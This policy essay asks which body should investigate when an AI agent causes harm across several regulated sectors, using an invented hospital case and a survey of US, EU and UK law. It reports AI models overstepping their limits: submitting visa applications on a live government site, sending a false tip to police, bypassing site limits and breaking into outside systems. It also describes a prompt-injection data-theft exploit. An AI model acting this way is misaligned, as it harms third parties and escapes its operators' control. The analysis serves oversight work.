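# Who investigates when an AI agent causes harm across several regulated sectors

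## What happens when one agent causes harm in several regulated sectors

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as payment interfaces, databases and web browsers. Organisations give agents access to the systems their staff use, so one agent can act in several industries during a single task. The law mostly treats those industries separately. In the United States, different agencies oversee banks, hospitals and electricity, and each can investigate harm in its own field. It is much less clear who should investigate when one agent causes harm in all of these fields at once.

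### The hospital case

In this invented case, a hospital group uses a purchasing agent to order supplies, schedule payments and manage energy contracts. The developer is the company that trained the agent's language model. A software vendor built that model into a purchasing product, and a cloud host supplies the servers. The hospital group is the deployer, the organisation that put the agent to work and set its permissions. A bank and an electricity utility each run an interface that the agent can use. The vendor, cloud host, bank and utility are all tool providers, which are companies whose software, interface or infrastructure the agent acts through. The events take place within ten days in a hot June.

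1. Day 1. The finance office tells the agent to cut spending by $3 million before the quarter ends on day 9. The agent's standing instructions add that savings must not affect patient care.
2. Day 1. The agent writes a plan with two parts. It will push supplier payments into the next quarter, and it will earn money by promising to reduce the hospitals' demand for power.
3. Day 2. Through the bank's interface, the agent moves 212 supplier payments to day 10. It has permission to schedule payments, and the bank accepts the changes.
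4. Day 3. The agent enrols three hospitals in the utility's demand-reduction scheme, which pays large customers to use less electricity when the grid runs short. It offers six megawatts, a figure that includes the cooling of wards.
5. Day 6. A medicine distributor's billing software puts the hospital group's overdue account on hold and cancels a delivery of intravenous antibiotics.
6. Day 8. A heatwave strains the grid, and the grid operator calls on the promised reduction. The building controls turn down the cooling until hospital engineers override them. The operator gets about one of the six megawatts it had counted on.
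7. Days 8 and 9. Doctors treat infected patients with second-choice drugs in overheated wards. Nine patients deteriorate and two of them die.
8. Day 10. The postponed payments fall due together, exceed the account's daily limit and fail.

The agent used valid credentials throughout, and most of the organisations involved would see a fairly ordinary event: the bank has a customer over its limit, the utility has a customer who delivered less than it promised, and the distributor has a late payer. The plan in step 2 connects these events. Some combination of the hospital group, the vendor, the developer and the cloud host holds the records of that plan, depending on how they set up the product.

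US regulators can claim jurisdiction over most of the steps, but each can reach the agent only through a company it regulates.

| Steps | Regulator with a claim | What the claim covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7: the instruction, the harm to patients | State health department; Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services | The hospitals' management and standard of care |
| 2: the agent's plan | Nobody clearly | |
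| 3 and 8: postponed and failed payments | The bank's supervisor, for example the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | The bank's controls over payments |
| 4 and 6: the power commitment and the shortfall | State utility commission; Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | The utility's scheme; the wholesale market and the reliability of the grid |
| 5: the cancelled delivery | State pharmacy regulator; Food and Drug Administration | The distributor's licence and handling of medicines, hardly its credit terms |

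Neither the Federal Trade Commission nor the Food and Drug Administration seems well placed to investigate step 2. The FTC can pursue unfair or deceptive practices in most industries, so it could ask whether the vendor oversold its product, but that is a different question from why the agent counted ward cooling as spare load. The FDA regulates software that counts as a medical device, but in 2016 Congress excluded software for the administrative support of a health care facility from that definition, and a purchasing agent looks like a clear example of such software.

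### Incidents, near misses and investigations

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an incident as an event involving the use of an AI agent that directly or indirectly causes harm. The harm in the hospital case was indirect, because the agent only moved a payment, and another company's software then affected the antibiotics order. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists four kinds of harm that make an event an AI incident: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights or of laws protecting them, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The hospital case clearly involves the first two, and the unpaid suppliers could probably make a case under the fourth.

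A near miss is an event that caused no harm but could foreseeably have done so. If the distributor had waited another week for its money and the weather had stayed mild, the same plan would have produced a near miss, even though the agent would have had the same flaws and the same excess permissions. Safety specialists collect near misses because they can reveal the same problems as harmful events. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts both near misses and harm events as incidents, and reports that there was no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. A narrower usage keeps "incident" for events that caused harm, so nobody has to ask each time whether anyone was hurt.

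An investigation establishes what happened and why. Public discussion often confuses it with receiving reports, responding to emergencies and assigning legal responsibility. One body can do more than one of these jobs, but they require different skills and powers and can interfere with each other.

Receiving reports is usually the first step, and it is difficult when several organisations each hold part of the information. Wei and Heim studied nine safety-critical US industries, including aviation, pharmaceuticals, dams and healthcare, and concluded that wide coverage matters most when information about incidents is spread among different parties. They cite a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, in which one central system supplied most of the reports to the Federal Aviation Administration but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff also added detail to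 7% of the reports that had already come from elsewhere. For pesticides, the parties that report or share data include farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and most state governments. The hospital case is more like pesticides than aviation. A system that took reports only from AI developers could easily miss it, since the developer might be the last of the six organisations to learn that anything had gone wrong.

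Emergency response means stopping the harm. On day 8 that would involve withdrawing the agent's permissions, restoring the cooling, finding antibiotics and warning the grid operator that the six megawatts will not arrive. Federal policy has paid a good deal of attention to this job. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quotes the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which calls for adding AI to existing incident response doctrine so that a system failure does as little damage as possible to critical services and infrastructure. Responders can do all of this without knowing why the agent behaved as it did, but they can also make the reason harder to find later, for example by wiping a server to restore a service.

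The main task of an investigation is to find causes. Ezell and colleagues borrow from the study of human error in fields such as aviation and treat an incident as the end of a chain of causes, which they sort into three types. System factors come from the agent's training and design, contextual factors come from its task, tools and information, and cognitive errors are failures in how it observes, understands, decides or acts. In this framework, cognitive errors are closest to the harm but arise from the other two types. The hospital case has possible causes of each type. Training may have rewarded the model for hitting numerical targets at the expense of vaguer instructions. The hospital group gave the agent wide permissions and a tight deadline. The agent may have mistaken ward cooling for load that the hospitals could do without. The developer is responsible for the training, the hospital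 group for the permissions, and the vendor for the product's design, so an investigator with access to only one of them will tend to find the causes that lie there.

Assigning legal responsibility means deciding who must pay, change their practices or face punishment. Wei and Heim report that systems built for both learning and accountability are rare because the two goals tend to require opposite designs. For example, a company will not volunteer its mistakes to an agency that may fine it for them. Whether the same conflict should keep investigators apart from courts and prosecutors is a separate and contested question.

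### Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents

In October 2026, the US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. The guidance contains ten voluntary practices, including some on keeping evidence, and uses the administration's term "super intelligence" for advanced AI. It defines a control incident as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator imposed to define the task or ensure human oversight. Those policies can be explicit or implicit. An event can qualify even if it causes no harm and affects no one outside the organisation running the agent.

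An older federal definition of a cybersecurity incident broadly covers events that jeopardise the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system without lawful authority, events that violate the law or security policies, and events that threaten to do either. NIST, NSA and CISA say that the AI system is the source of the trouble in a control incident, whereas a system or the information in it is the target in a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without anyone directing it to. An agent can also cross its limits without any intrusion. The three agencies give as examples manipulating physical equipment in unauthorised ways and executing unauthorised financial transactions, which are close to the hospital case.

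The three agencies class prompt injection differently. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text where an agent will read it, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Ezell and colleagues describe an exploit against Microsoft 365 Copilot in which testers acting as attackers emailed malicious instructions and extracted a user's sensitive information without the user's knowledge. Under the federal definition, an action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed it. An agent that obeys a planted instruction is therefore taking an instructed action, which the agencies do not treat as the primary cause of a control incident. They treat a backdoor deliberately hidden in a model the same way. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, defends this distinction on the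 ground that the events differ in kind even where the headlines look alike, because only one involves somebody trying to make the system misbehave. They also require different responses. An attack calls for finding the attacker and blocking the route, whereas an agent that exceeds its limits unprompted raises questions about its training, its instructions and the controls around it.

The distinction is useful, but it cannot settle in advance who should investigate the hospital case, because classifying each step requires an investigation. Step 4 looks like a control incident, because the agent committed ward cooling despite a standing instruction to protect patient care. Step 3 is harder to classify. The finance office asked for savings and had given the agent permission to schedule payments, so postponing them was arguably what the agent had been asked to do, unless it had reason to expect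 that a distributor would stop delivering. Suppose instead that one supplier had hidden a line of text in an invoice telling the agent to pay everybody else late. The timeline and the harm to patients would be the same, but step 3 would be the result of an attack. Only someone who can see what the agent read before it acted can tell these versions apart.

The guidance also has a narrower audience than the hospital case would need. NIST, NSA and CISA wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they add that the practices may also apply to deployers. The practices include coordinating with affected parties and giving outsiders a channel to report problems, but Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The complaint seems fair for the hospital's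 patients and the unpaid suppliers, because the practices are voluntary and cover how companies should manage an incident without making any outside body responsible for explaining it.

### What agents have done so far

The clearest real example of an agent crossing into a public system became known a week before the federal guidance appeared. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. According to Hoefer, the practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) cites a department official who said the model had filed one non-immigrant visa application in May and 19 in August through the publicly available form. The applications were incomplete, and the department processed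 none of them. The official said the department's systems had not been compromised or hacked.

Hoefer reads this as the kind of control incident that the federal guidance describes, and that seems right. The model had a defined task in a practice environment and left it without instruction from anyone and without needing an intrusion. Under a definition based on harm, the episode would be at most a near miss. The label affects what outsiders hear about, because a rule that required reports only after harm would not have covered the applications.

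Anthropic disclosed the visa applications along with other cases. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company sorted them into four groups: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, bypassing restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits in a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

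The White House took a harsher view. Its new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, spoke of "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems" and said AI companies must immediately disclose incidents and remedy any harm. It also demanded cooperation with law enforcement. Curi and colleagues noted that the statement left enforcement and penalties unclear. The statement also did not name an outside body to establish why the model had behaved as it did, and the published explanation came from the developer.

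In another of the disclosed cases, an Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected it in late September and the department heard about it in early October, and the police criticised the delay. A false tip can waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person, and for about two months nobody who could have withdrawn this one knew it was false.

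Other well-documented incidents came from cybersecurity tests and involved actual intrusions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, deliberately enabled internet access. A model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The largest such incident occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

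None of these incidents was a three-sector disaster, such as a cancelled medicine delivery combined with a power shortfall. They began in tests or in a developer's internal use, and the documented harm was mostly damage to computer systems and time people spent dealing with it. This is only somewhat reassuring about the present, because an event like the hospital case could be mistaken for several unrelated ones if each sector recorded only its own part.

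The real cases were also easier to investigate than the hospital case would be, because Anthropic held the transcripts of its own models' runs. Its initial search of roughly 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four intrusions. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automated first pass flagged. The second search found all four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. In the hospital case, no single company could run such a search. The developer might hold the model's outputs without knowing that a delivery had failed. The hospital group would know about the patients but might have no record of the reasoning behind the plan. The bank and the utility would each have a list of valid instructions from a customer in good standing.

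## Leaving the investigation to existing regulators

The simplest answer is to let each existing regulator investigate the part of an incident that falls within its own industry. The US government generally prefers to use existing agencies for AI policy. In March, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Congress not to "create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and to rely on industry-led standards and "existing regulatory bodies with subject matter expertise". These are only recommendations, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the framework does not direct any agency to act.

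The first argument for this approach is that existing regulators know their sectors. A bank examiner already knows what a daily payment limit is for, and a grid engineer can judge whether a shortfall of five megawatts mattered on a hot afternoon. A new AI agency would have to learn both. Existing regulators also have legal powers they could use the day after an incident, whereas Congress could take years to create a new agency, which could then take years more to hire its staff. Most laws on fraud, safety and patient care also apply regardless of the tool a company uses. If a purchasing clerk had postponed the 212 payments in the hospital case, the bank's supervisor and the state health department would have had the same powers and much the same questions.

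Regulators often make this argument themselves. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said in 2023 that there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". Four British regulators that work together as the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum wrote in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) that AI agents "do not fall outside existing UK regimes". The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed US financial regulators in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and found that they oversee AI mainly through existing laws, guidance and examinations.

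The White House objects to a new rulemaker, but an investigator does not need to make rules. Someone could therefore accept the framework and still want a new body that only establishes causes. Whether existing regulators could do that job depends on what each is allowed to examine.

### What US regulators can examine

Bank regulators have unusually good access to suppliers. According to GAO, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency can examine certain services that outside companies perform for a bank as if the bank performed them on its own premises. If the bank in the hospital case had bought its payment interface from a technology company, its supervisor could probably ask that company why the interface let one customer's software postpone so many payments.

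However, this power covers only work done for the bank, and the purchasing agent worked for one of the bank's customers. The vendor and the developer supplied nothing to the bank, so its supervisor has no obvious right to examine them. That would change if the bank had offered the same agent to its business customers as part of its own service. The supervisor's access would therefore depend on who had bought the software, even if the agent did the same damage.

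Oversight of credit unions has a more basic gap. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) evaluates how credit unions manage their suppliers but, unlike the bank regulators, has no authority to examine the suppliers' services. Credit unions rely heavily on outside technology because they typically cannot afford to build AI systems themselves. NCUA officials told GAO that credit unions use outside AI models for loan decisions, stress testing, data processing and customer support. If the hospital group had banked with a credit union and a supplier's payment software had been faulty, NCUA could have asked the credit union how it chose and monitored the supplier but could not have examined the supplier directly.

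GAO recommended in 2015 that Congress consider giving NCUA this authority. Congress had not done so by February 2025, and GAO repeated the recommendation that May. NCUA's chairman acknowledged it but warned that the authority could reduce the quality and quantity of services that credit unions receive and create financial and operational risks for them. GAO maintained its position. The trade-off is real, since a small software company might stop serving credit unions if doing so subjected it to federal examination. But the episode weakens the claim that relying on existing regulators requires no new statute, because officials had known about this gap for a decade and closing it would still take an act of Congress.

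In healthcare, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs a reporting system for medical devices. A hospital has ten working days to report a death that a device may have caused or contributed to. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions, and it must investigate each event and evaluate the cause. The FDA can then inspect the manufacturer. This system would be a good starting point for an investigation if an agent had changed the settings of infusion pumps. But the purchasing agent in the hospital case probably does not count as a device, so the two deaths would not produce a device report about it.

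The Office for Civil Rights, the privacy office of the Department of Health and Human Services, can follow patient data through a chain of companies. Its rules apply to hospitals and their "business associates", which include vendors and cloud hosts that handle patient information for them, and it can demand records from all of these companies. The office would have a strong claim to investigate if an agent had exposed or improperly altered medical records, but an agent that buys antibiotics may never see a patient's name. Even if the agent had read patient records while estimating how much cooling the wards needed, the office would mainly ask whether the companies had protected the data and would have little reason to ask why the antibiotics never arrived.

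The electricity industry has the most developed system for finding causes. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale power markets and, through the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the reliability of the grid. Under NERC's event analysis programme, a company that has a significant disturbance writes a short report, analyses the event more fully if it is serious enough, and helps NERC draw lessons for the rest of the industry. FERC and NERC staff also investigate the largest failures jointly. After the Texas blackouts of February 2021, they traced about three in ten power plant failures to fuel problems, mostly with the natural gas supply.

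That inquiry is good evidence for the sector-based approach, because its investigators traced the causes from their own industry into another. They had less power to fix the problems they found, because neither FERC nor NERC sets reliability standards for gas wells and processing plants. They therefore had to address some of their recommendations to Congress, state legislatures and other regulators.

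The hospital case would probably be too small for any of this. For example, NERC's mandatory reporting standard applies when operators deliberately cut off at least 100 megawatts of firm load in an emergency, and the hospitals' load was about five megawatts below that. Such thresholds make sense for keeping the grid running, but less sense for detecting an agent that killed patients while having only a minor effect on the grid.

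FERC has one power that reaches beyond the companies it normally regulates, a rule against market manipulation that applies to anyone trading in or affecting the wholesale markets it oversees, including large electricity customers. In 2013 Rumford Paper, a mill in Maine, paid a $10 million penalty and gave up about $2.8 million to settle FERC's allegation that it had inflated its normal demand to earn money for reductions it never made. The hospital group also sold a reduction it could not deliver. If the scheme fed into a wholesale market, FERC could open an inquiry and subpoena relevant records, possibly including the agent's plan. But it would be looking for fraud, which requires intent or recklessness, and it is unclear whose state of mind would count when an agent made the offer. FERC would also have no particular reason to read the part of the plan about supplier payments.

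A regulator can also know its industry well without knowing how AI models behave. Bank and credit union regulators told GAO that poor explainability, or difficulty understanding how and why a model produces its outputs, can hinder independent review and audit. Three private-sector organisations worried that examiners without AI experience would burden companies with unwarranted examinations. The financial regulators have responded with training, specialist hiring and working groups. This seems likely to help with routine supervision, but in the hospital case, investigators would have to work out whether the model misinterpreted its instructions or gave too much weight to the savings target. A bank examiner and a hospital inspector might each need to hire the same few specialists to do that.

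### What AI-specific laws add

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require some AI companies to report serious incidents. These laws fill part of the gap because they apply to AI companies directly, whatever industry their customers are in.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to national authorities | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | High-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
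| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the AI Office | Without undue delay | In force; the AI Office could enforce it from August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Signed in December 2025; duties due to start in January 2027 |

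Article 73 has the broadest definition of harm. The EU's definition of a serious incident, which Springlex reproduces in *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, covers events in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law. Two deaths after a cancelled delivery would arguably meet that test. But the reporting duty applies only to high-risk systems. The Act's list of these includes AI used as a safety component in electricity supply and some AI in medical devices. A purchasing agent probably falls outside the list, even if it signs energy contracts for a hospital.

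In July 2026, the European Union also adopted amendments that delayed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendments did not postpone the reporting duty in Article 73, but they postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so the duty seems to have little to apply to until then.

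Once a report arrives, the company does most of the investigating. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must "perform the necessary investigations" without delay and tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include ordering a withdrawal or recall. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* lists the purposes of the regime as early warning, accountability, timely correction and public trust. A regulator can pursue all four while relying on the provider's account of what went wrong. In the hospital case, the provider would be the vendor, which has an interest in finding that the hospital group set the permissions badly.

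EU law also leaves some incidents to sector regulators. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, the draft guidance says that companies in industries with equivalent reporting rules need to report serious incidents under Article 73 only when they involve violations of fundamental rights. This spares device manufacturers from filing the same report twice, but it keeps reports of deaths and technical failures in separate sector systems.

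The EU's AI Office, which is part of the Commission, can go directly to the developer of a general-purpose model. Article 55 of the AI Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires developers of the most advanced models to track, document and report serious incidents. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office has been able since 2 August 2026 to request documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, seek the model's withdrawal. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if those fail.

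If the hospital case happened in an EU country, leaving it to existing regulators would still involve several investigators. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes how the AI Office and national authorities divide the work. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and also AI systems built by the same provider as their underlying model. In the hospital case the vendor and the developer are separate companies, so the AI Office would deal with the model and a national authority with the product. The banking, health and energy regulators would keep their usual roles.

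Investigating is easier if one company makes both. Under the July amendments, AI Office officials can then enter the company's premises in the EU, copy its data, question its staff, and order it to preserve documents and explain how its system works. The amendments make exceptions for systems related to regulated products such as medical devices, for critical infrastructure, and for certain systems provided by financial institutions. These exceptions cover parts of health, electricity and banking, the three sectors in the hospital case. A national authority that suspects a breach by a company under the AI Office's supervision can ask the office to step in, but the office has up to four months to say whether it will. In that time, the company could routinely delete its activity logs unless someone had already ordered it to keep them.

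The AI Office's first uses of its powers have concerned the agents that broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026. It sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, which Euronews described as a first test of enforcement (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient (*EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). Stanciuc reported on 6 December that formal investigations could open that month (*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

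Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives one reason for the disagreement. The duties in Article 55 begin when a developer places a model on the market, but OpenAI said an unreleased research model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. The hospital's agent would run on a commercial model, so the model's developer could not easily use this argument.

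The same article describes a separate case in which OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and posted about 18,000 messages over two months. OpenAI filed an incident report, but the Commission would not say when. The EU's code of practice gives developers five days to report cybersecurity breaches and 15 days to report serious harm, but it has no obvious deadline for agents that misbehave without causing measurable damage. Outside researchers discovered the wiki activity, which is a problem for any system that relies on the developer to notice first. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says that OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, involving the software repository RubyGems, and that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before the duty to report applies.

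The AI Office also has few people for this work. Before its enforcement powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

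California's SB 53 is narrower. It covers developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power, and it defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two involve death or bodily injury, resulting from either theft of or tampering with a model's weights or loss of control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Only loss of control seems plausible in the hospital case, and the developer could reasonably reply that an agent scheduling payments with valid credentials was never out of control.

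The Office of Emergency Services must also accept reports from the public, so a doctor at one of the hospitals could alert it. The office can share reports with other parts of government, and from 2027 it must produce an anonymised annual summary. SB 53 does not give the office the job of investigating causes. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers, including for failing to report.

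New York has put its AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, so the new staff will work alongside people who know how to examine companies. PJ Media's *Trump's National Policy Framework on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts this choice with the White House's opposition to new rulemaking bodies.

Both state laws conflict with the White House's wider plan. DLA Piper (2026) traces the March framework to a December 2025 executive order that called for a uniform federal policy overriding conflicting state AI laws. The framework would bar states from regulating AI development, but it contains no federal duty to report incidents that would replace the state ones. If Congress followed it closely, existing regulators would keep their responsibilities but could lose two of the few laws that require a developer to tell a public authority when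 something has gone wrong.

### Coordination between regulators

Supporters of existing regulators can answer much of this by proposing that the regulators work together. The UK has a standing arrangement for this, the DRCF, which brings together the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commissioner's Office and Ofcom, the communications regulator. The DRCF's paper on agents describes a retail assistant that could raise questions about data protection, network security, financial rules, online safety and consumer law in a single deployment.

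The forum warns that limited transparency and cascading errors in multi-agent systems can make it harder to establish who is responsible, and that harm can arise across a network even when each agent looks benign. It suggests mapping these systems, and possibly using "transparency agents", to help trace causes. The Information Commissioner's Office also requires traceable logs, which could be useful evidence when an agent handles personal data.

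The DRCF would still be a poor fit for the hospital case. Its members include a financial regulator and a data protection regulator, but none is responsible for hospitals, medicines or electricity. The paper is explicitly not a statement of policy, and its plans cover research and a consistent approach to regulation but not joint investigations of incidents. Adding health and energy regulators would be fairly easy, but the enlarged forum would still need a way to decide who collects the evidence and who writes the account of what happened.

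In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (2026), which brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, proposed 12 practices for financial institutions that use AI. The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) quotes the board's warning that the risks of autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed". These risks include unauthorised actions and disruption to connected systems. Staff may not notice an agent straying from its task or be able to stop it quickly. The board urged firms to set clear boundaries on AI use and build in safeguards.

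The warning describes the hospital case quite well, but the practices are non-binding and meant for banks and other financial institutions, so the hospital group would have no reason to follow them. The board expected to publish a final version in October. Its members can compare what they have learned about agents in finance across many countries, but none of them would learn from this that a postponed payment had stopped a delivery of antibiotics.

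A UK regulator confirmed that it was monitoring the summer's agent break-ins. The Next Web's *UK regulator says it is watching rogue AI agents* reported that the UK, the EU and the US were each following them with different powers and on different timetables.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The outage of 19 July 2024 is the best available test of how sector regulators handle one technical failure across many industries, although it involved no AI agent or attacker. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand. Airlines cancelled flights, hospitals lost access to systems, and banks had trouble serving customers.

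CrowdStrike itself explained the technical cause. After the update, a component tried to read a 21st input when the software had supplied only 20. The component read beyond the memory it was supposed to use, and the computer crashed. The company's tests had missed the mismatch, and it had sent the update to all customers at once instead of in stages. Other organisations examined parts of what followed.

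| Who | What they examined | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Why the update crashed computers | A detailed technical analysis on 6 August 2024 |
| US Department of Transportation | Delta Air Lines' treatment of passengers after about 7,000 cancelled flights | An investigation opened on 23 July 2024 |
| UK Financial Conduct Authority | How financial firms coped | Published lessons for firms in October 2024 |
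| A subcommittee of the US House of Representatives | CrowdStrike's mistakes and its changes since | A public hearing with a company executive in September 2024 |
| Researchers at the University of California San Diego | Which hospital services went offline | A study in July 2025 |

No public body appears to have examined the whole event. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel for major cyber incidents, never reviewed it. CrowdStrike disclosed in 2025 that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had asked it for information about the outage, but both agencies enforce the law, and they also asked how the company reported revenue.

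The sector regulators asked sensible questions. Passengers needed to know whether Delta had treated them lawfully, and the FCA's lessons could help banks prepare for the next failure of a supplier. Officials paid less attention to the effects on patients. The San Diego researchers monitored hospital networks from outside and detected disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 hospitals they could measure. About a fifth of the services that failed dealt directly with patients. The researchers could not tell how many patients were harmed, and CrowdStrike disputed their findings. A health regulator with access to hospital records could have learned much more, but US health regulators do not appear to have published a comparable study.

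Members of Congress briefly asked whether hospitals, airlines and banks should all let one supplier push updates deep into their computers without a way to delay them, a question that belonged to no single sector. CrowdStrike introduced staged releases and gave customers more control, and Microsoft met security companies to discuss safer designs. These changes may well have been right, but the companies chose them largely on their own.

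A supporter of existing regulators could fairly point out that the public had a full technical explanation within three weeks without a new agency. It came that quickly in large part because computers in every industry crashed in the same way on the same morning, engineers could reproduce the fault, and CrowdStrike had a strong commercial reason to explain itself. The hospital case has none of these advantages. Its effects would look unrelated, so the regulators might not realise they had anything to coordinate.

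## An independent safety board on the NTSB model

A safety board is a permanent public body that investigates accidents to prevent future ones and has no power to punish. Its investigators can follow a chain of causes from one company to another without first asking which company broke a rule, which the hospital case seems to require. Most people who propose such a board for AI have in mind the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation, rail, road, pipeline and marine accidents.

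Congress set up the NTSB inside the Department of Transportation in 1967, then separated the two under a 1974 law because the board might have to criticise the department. *Fly By*, by Featherston and Sterman, quotes that law's reasoning that such an agency must be "totally separate and independent from any other".

### How the NTSB investigates an accident

An investigation starts with a notification. Aircraft operators must tell the NTSB about an accident immediately, and NTSB managers then decide how to respond. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, investigators were examining the aircraft in Portland less than 22 hours later. The NTSB must investigate every civil aircraft accident, but it chooses which road accidents to investigate. According to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*, the agency sometimes joins later, when another authority's investigation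 finds a critical safety issue.

In the hospital case, a board would probably start late, because nobody would report a three-sector accident on day 8. It could begin only after someone, perhaps a state inspector who asked why the antibiotics never came, noticed that the same agent had caused the deaths and the power shortfall.

The NTSB next sends a "go-team" of specialists, who take turns being on call around the clock. An investigator-in-charge leads the team, and each specialist covers a defined subject. In aviation, these include engines, aircraft systems, air traffic control, weather and human performance (such as fatigue, training and equipment design). Some specialists, including those in human performance, work on all kinds of accidents, while track engineers and signal experts join only railway cases. An AI board could copy this by keeping permanent experts on models and activity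 logs and adding a pharmacist or a grid engineer when a case needed one.

Much of the expertise in an NTSB investigation comes from outside the agency. Through its party system, the NTSB invites organisations with relevant technical knowledge to take part, such as the airline, the aircraft and engine manufacturers, and the pilots' union. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is a party by law, and the NTSB has complete discretion over the rest. According to NTSB's *The Party System*, no one in a legal or litigation role may take part, and all party members report to the NTSB. NTSB specialists lead their working groups, and the team meets every evening while at the scene. According to an older NTSB *Aviation Investigation Manual*, a major case could involve more than 100 technical specialists from up to a dozen parties.

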